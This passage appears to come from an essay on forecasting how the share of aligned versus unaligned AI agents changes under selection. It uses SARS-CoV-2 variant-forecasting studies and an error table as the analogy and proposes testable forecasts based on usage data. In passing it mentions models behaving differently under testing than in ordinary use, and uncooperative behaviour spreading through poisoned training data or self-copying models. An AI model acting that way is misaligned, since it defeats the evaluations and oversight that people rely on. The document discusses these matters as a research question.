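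Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, tested how well such models forecast variants' shares in eight countries during 2022. Their simplest model gives each variant a constant growth advantage, so it is the replicator equation with several types. For two dates in each month, they gave the model only the sequences available by then and compared its forecasts with the shares calculated from later data. They also tested a baseline that assumed the most recent known shares would not change.

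The table shows errors in forecasts 30 days ahead, in percentage points.

| Country | Sequences collected in 2022 | Median error | Mean error | Mean error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.0 million | 0.7 | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| United Kingdom | 1.2 million | 0.7 | 5.8 | 13.9 |
| South Africa | 16,000 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 21.4 |
| Vietnam | 6,000 | 1.1 | 11.6 | 33.2 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 2,300 | 1.9 | 12.0 | 38.6 |

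The model easily beat the baseline everywhere. Most of its forecasts were very accurate and a few were badly wrong, which explains the gap between the median and the mean. The model was also overconfident. In the countries with the most data, its 95% ranges contained the true figure less than half the time. Abousamra and colleagues suspect this was partly because variants' growth advantages changed as the variants evolved, which a constant s can't capture.

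More complicated models did about as well as the simple one. About 200 sequences a week were enough for fairly good forecasts, and having more than 1,000 improved them only slightly. Combining data from several countries helped most where sequences were scarce.

New variants caused much of the difficulty in forecasting. Estimates of a variant's advantage changed sharply during its first one to three weeks, when researchers had few sequences and had observed its growth only briefly. *Predicting the Trajectory of Replacements of SARS-CoV-2 Variants Using Relative Reproduction Numbers* found that forecasts made when the Delta variant's share was 5% or 10% overestimated its rise, while those made from 15% onwards fitted well.

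A model also can't include a variant that doesn't exist yet. In *Analysis of 6.4 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes identifies mutations associated with fitness*, forecasts for the most important variants were reliable for one to two months, after which a completely new strain tended to disrupt them. Better estimates of current growth rates would not remove that limit.

People forecasting AI agents' values would have a much weaker signal than those forecasting COVID variants. Delta went from 50% to 90% of infections in 18 days. At s = 0.05 with six-month generations, an unaligned type would take 21 years to make the same gain. The successful variant forecasts also covered fewer generations. If one infection leads to the next after three to five days, a 30-day forecast covers six to ten generations, compared with 90 in the AI example.

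Forecasts of AI values also have less data to draw on than forecasts of viral variants. A genetic sequence identifies a variant, and laboratories put their sequences in a shared database. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how much AIs with different values are used, and a model's values have to be inferred from tests, where it may behave differently than in ordinary use. Researchers can also watch the same variants compete in many countries. They get fewer such observations of AI because a few AI families compete in what is largely one world market.

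### What would make an AI forecast testable

A forecast that the aligned share of agents will fall from 99% to 50% in 45 years is practically untestable, because for years it would hardly differ from a forecast of no change. The same selective disadvantage s is much easier to test where the two types are equally common and generations are short. For example, a 5% disadvantage per week would lower the aligned share from 50% to about 37% in ten weeks.

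A testable forecast might be that, among paid coding requests on a named routing service, models that pass a fixed honesty test will fall from 50% of use to between 35% and 40% in ten weeks. That range corresponds to an s between 0.04 and 0.06 per week. The forecaster would have to publish the forecast in advance, along with the test, the unit of use and a rule for handling new models. The forecast should also be more accurate than a guess that nothing will change. One success could be luck, so the forecaster would need to make many such forecasts and count how often the result fell within the stated range.

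Researchers could start by testing forecasts on existing data, as Abousamra and colleagues did. They could fit a model to OpenRouter's usage records up to some date and use it to predict the following month. The first trial could leave values out and test only whether growth advantages predict which AI model versions gain share. If that failed, there would be little reason to trust the same equations to forecast values, which are harder to measure and probably have smaller effects.

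Including values in such a replay would require running the same test on all the old models, so developers would have to keep those models available. EleutherAI recommends preserving old audit methods and development settings for similar reasons. It also suggests estimating "reproduction numbers" for uncooperative behaviour, much as epidemiologists do for a disease, with a separate number for each way the behaviour could spread, such as through poisoned training data or models that copy themselves.

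EleutherAI's model already makes one testable prediction, which is that the trend in uncooperative behaviour will probably bend upwards as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. If AI came to do most of that work and audits of constant quality found no such bend, at least one of the model's main estimates would need to change.
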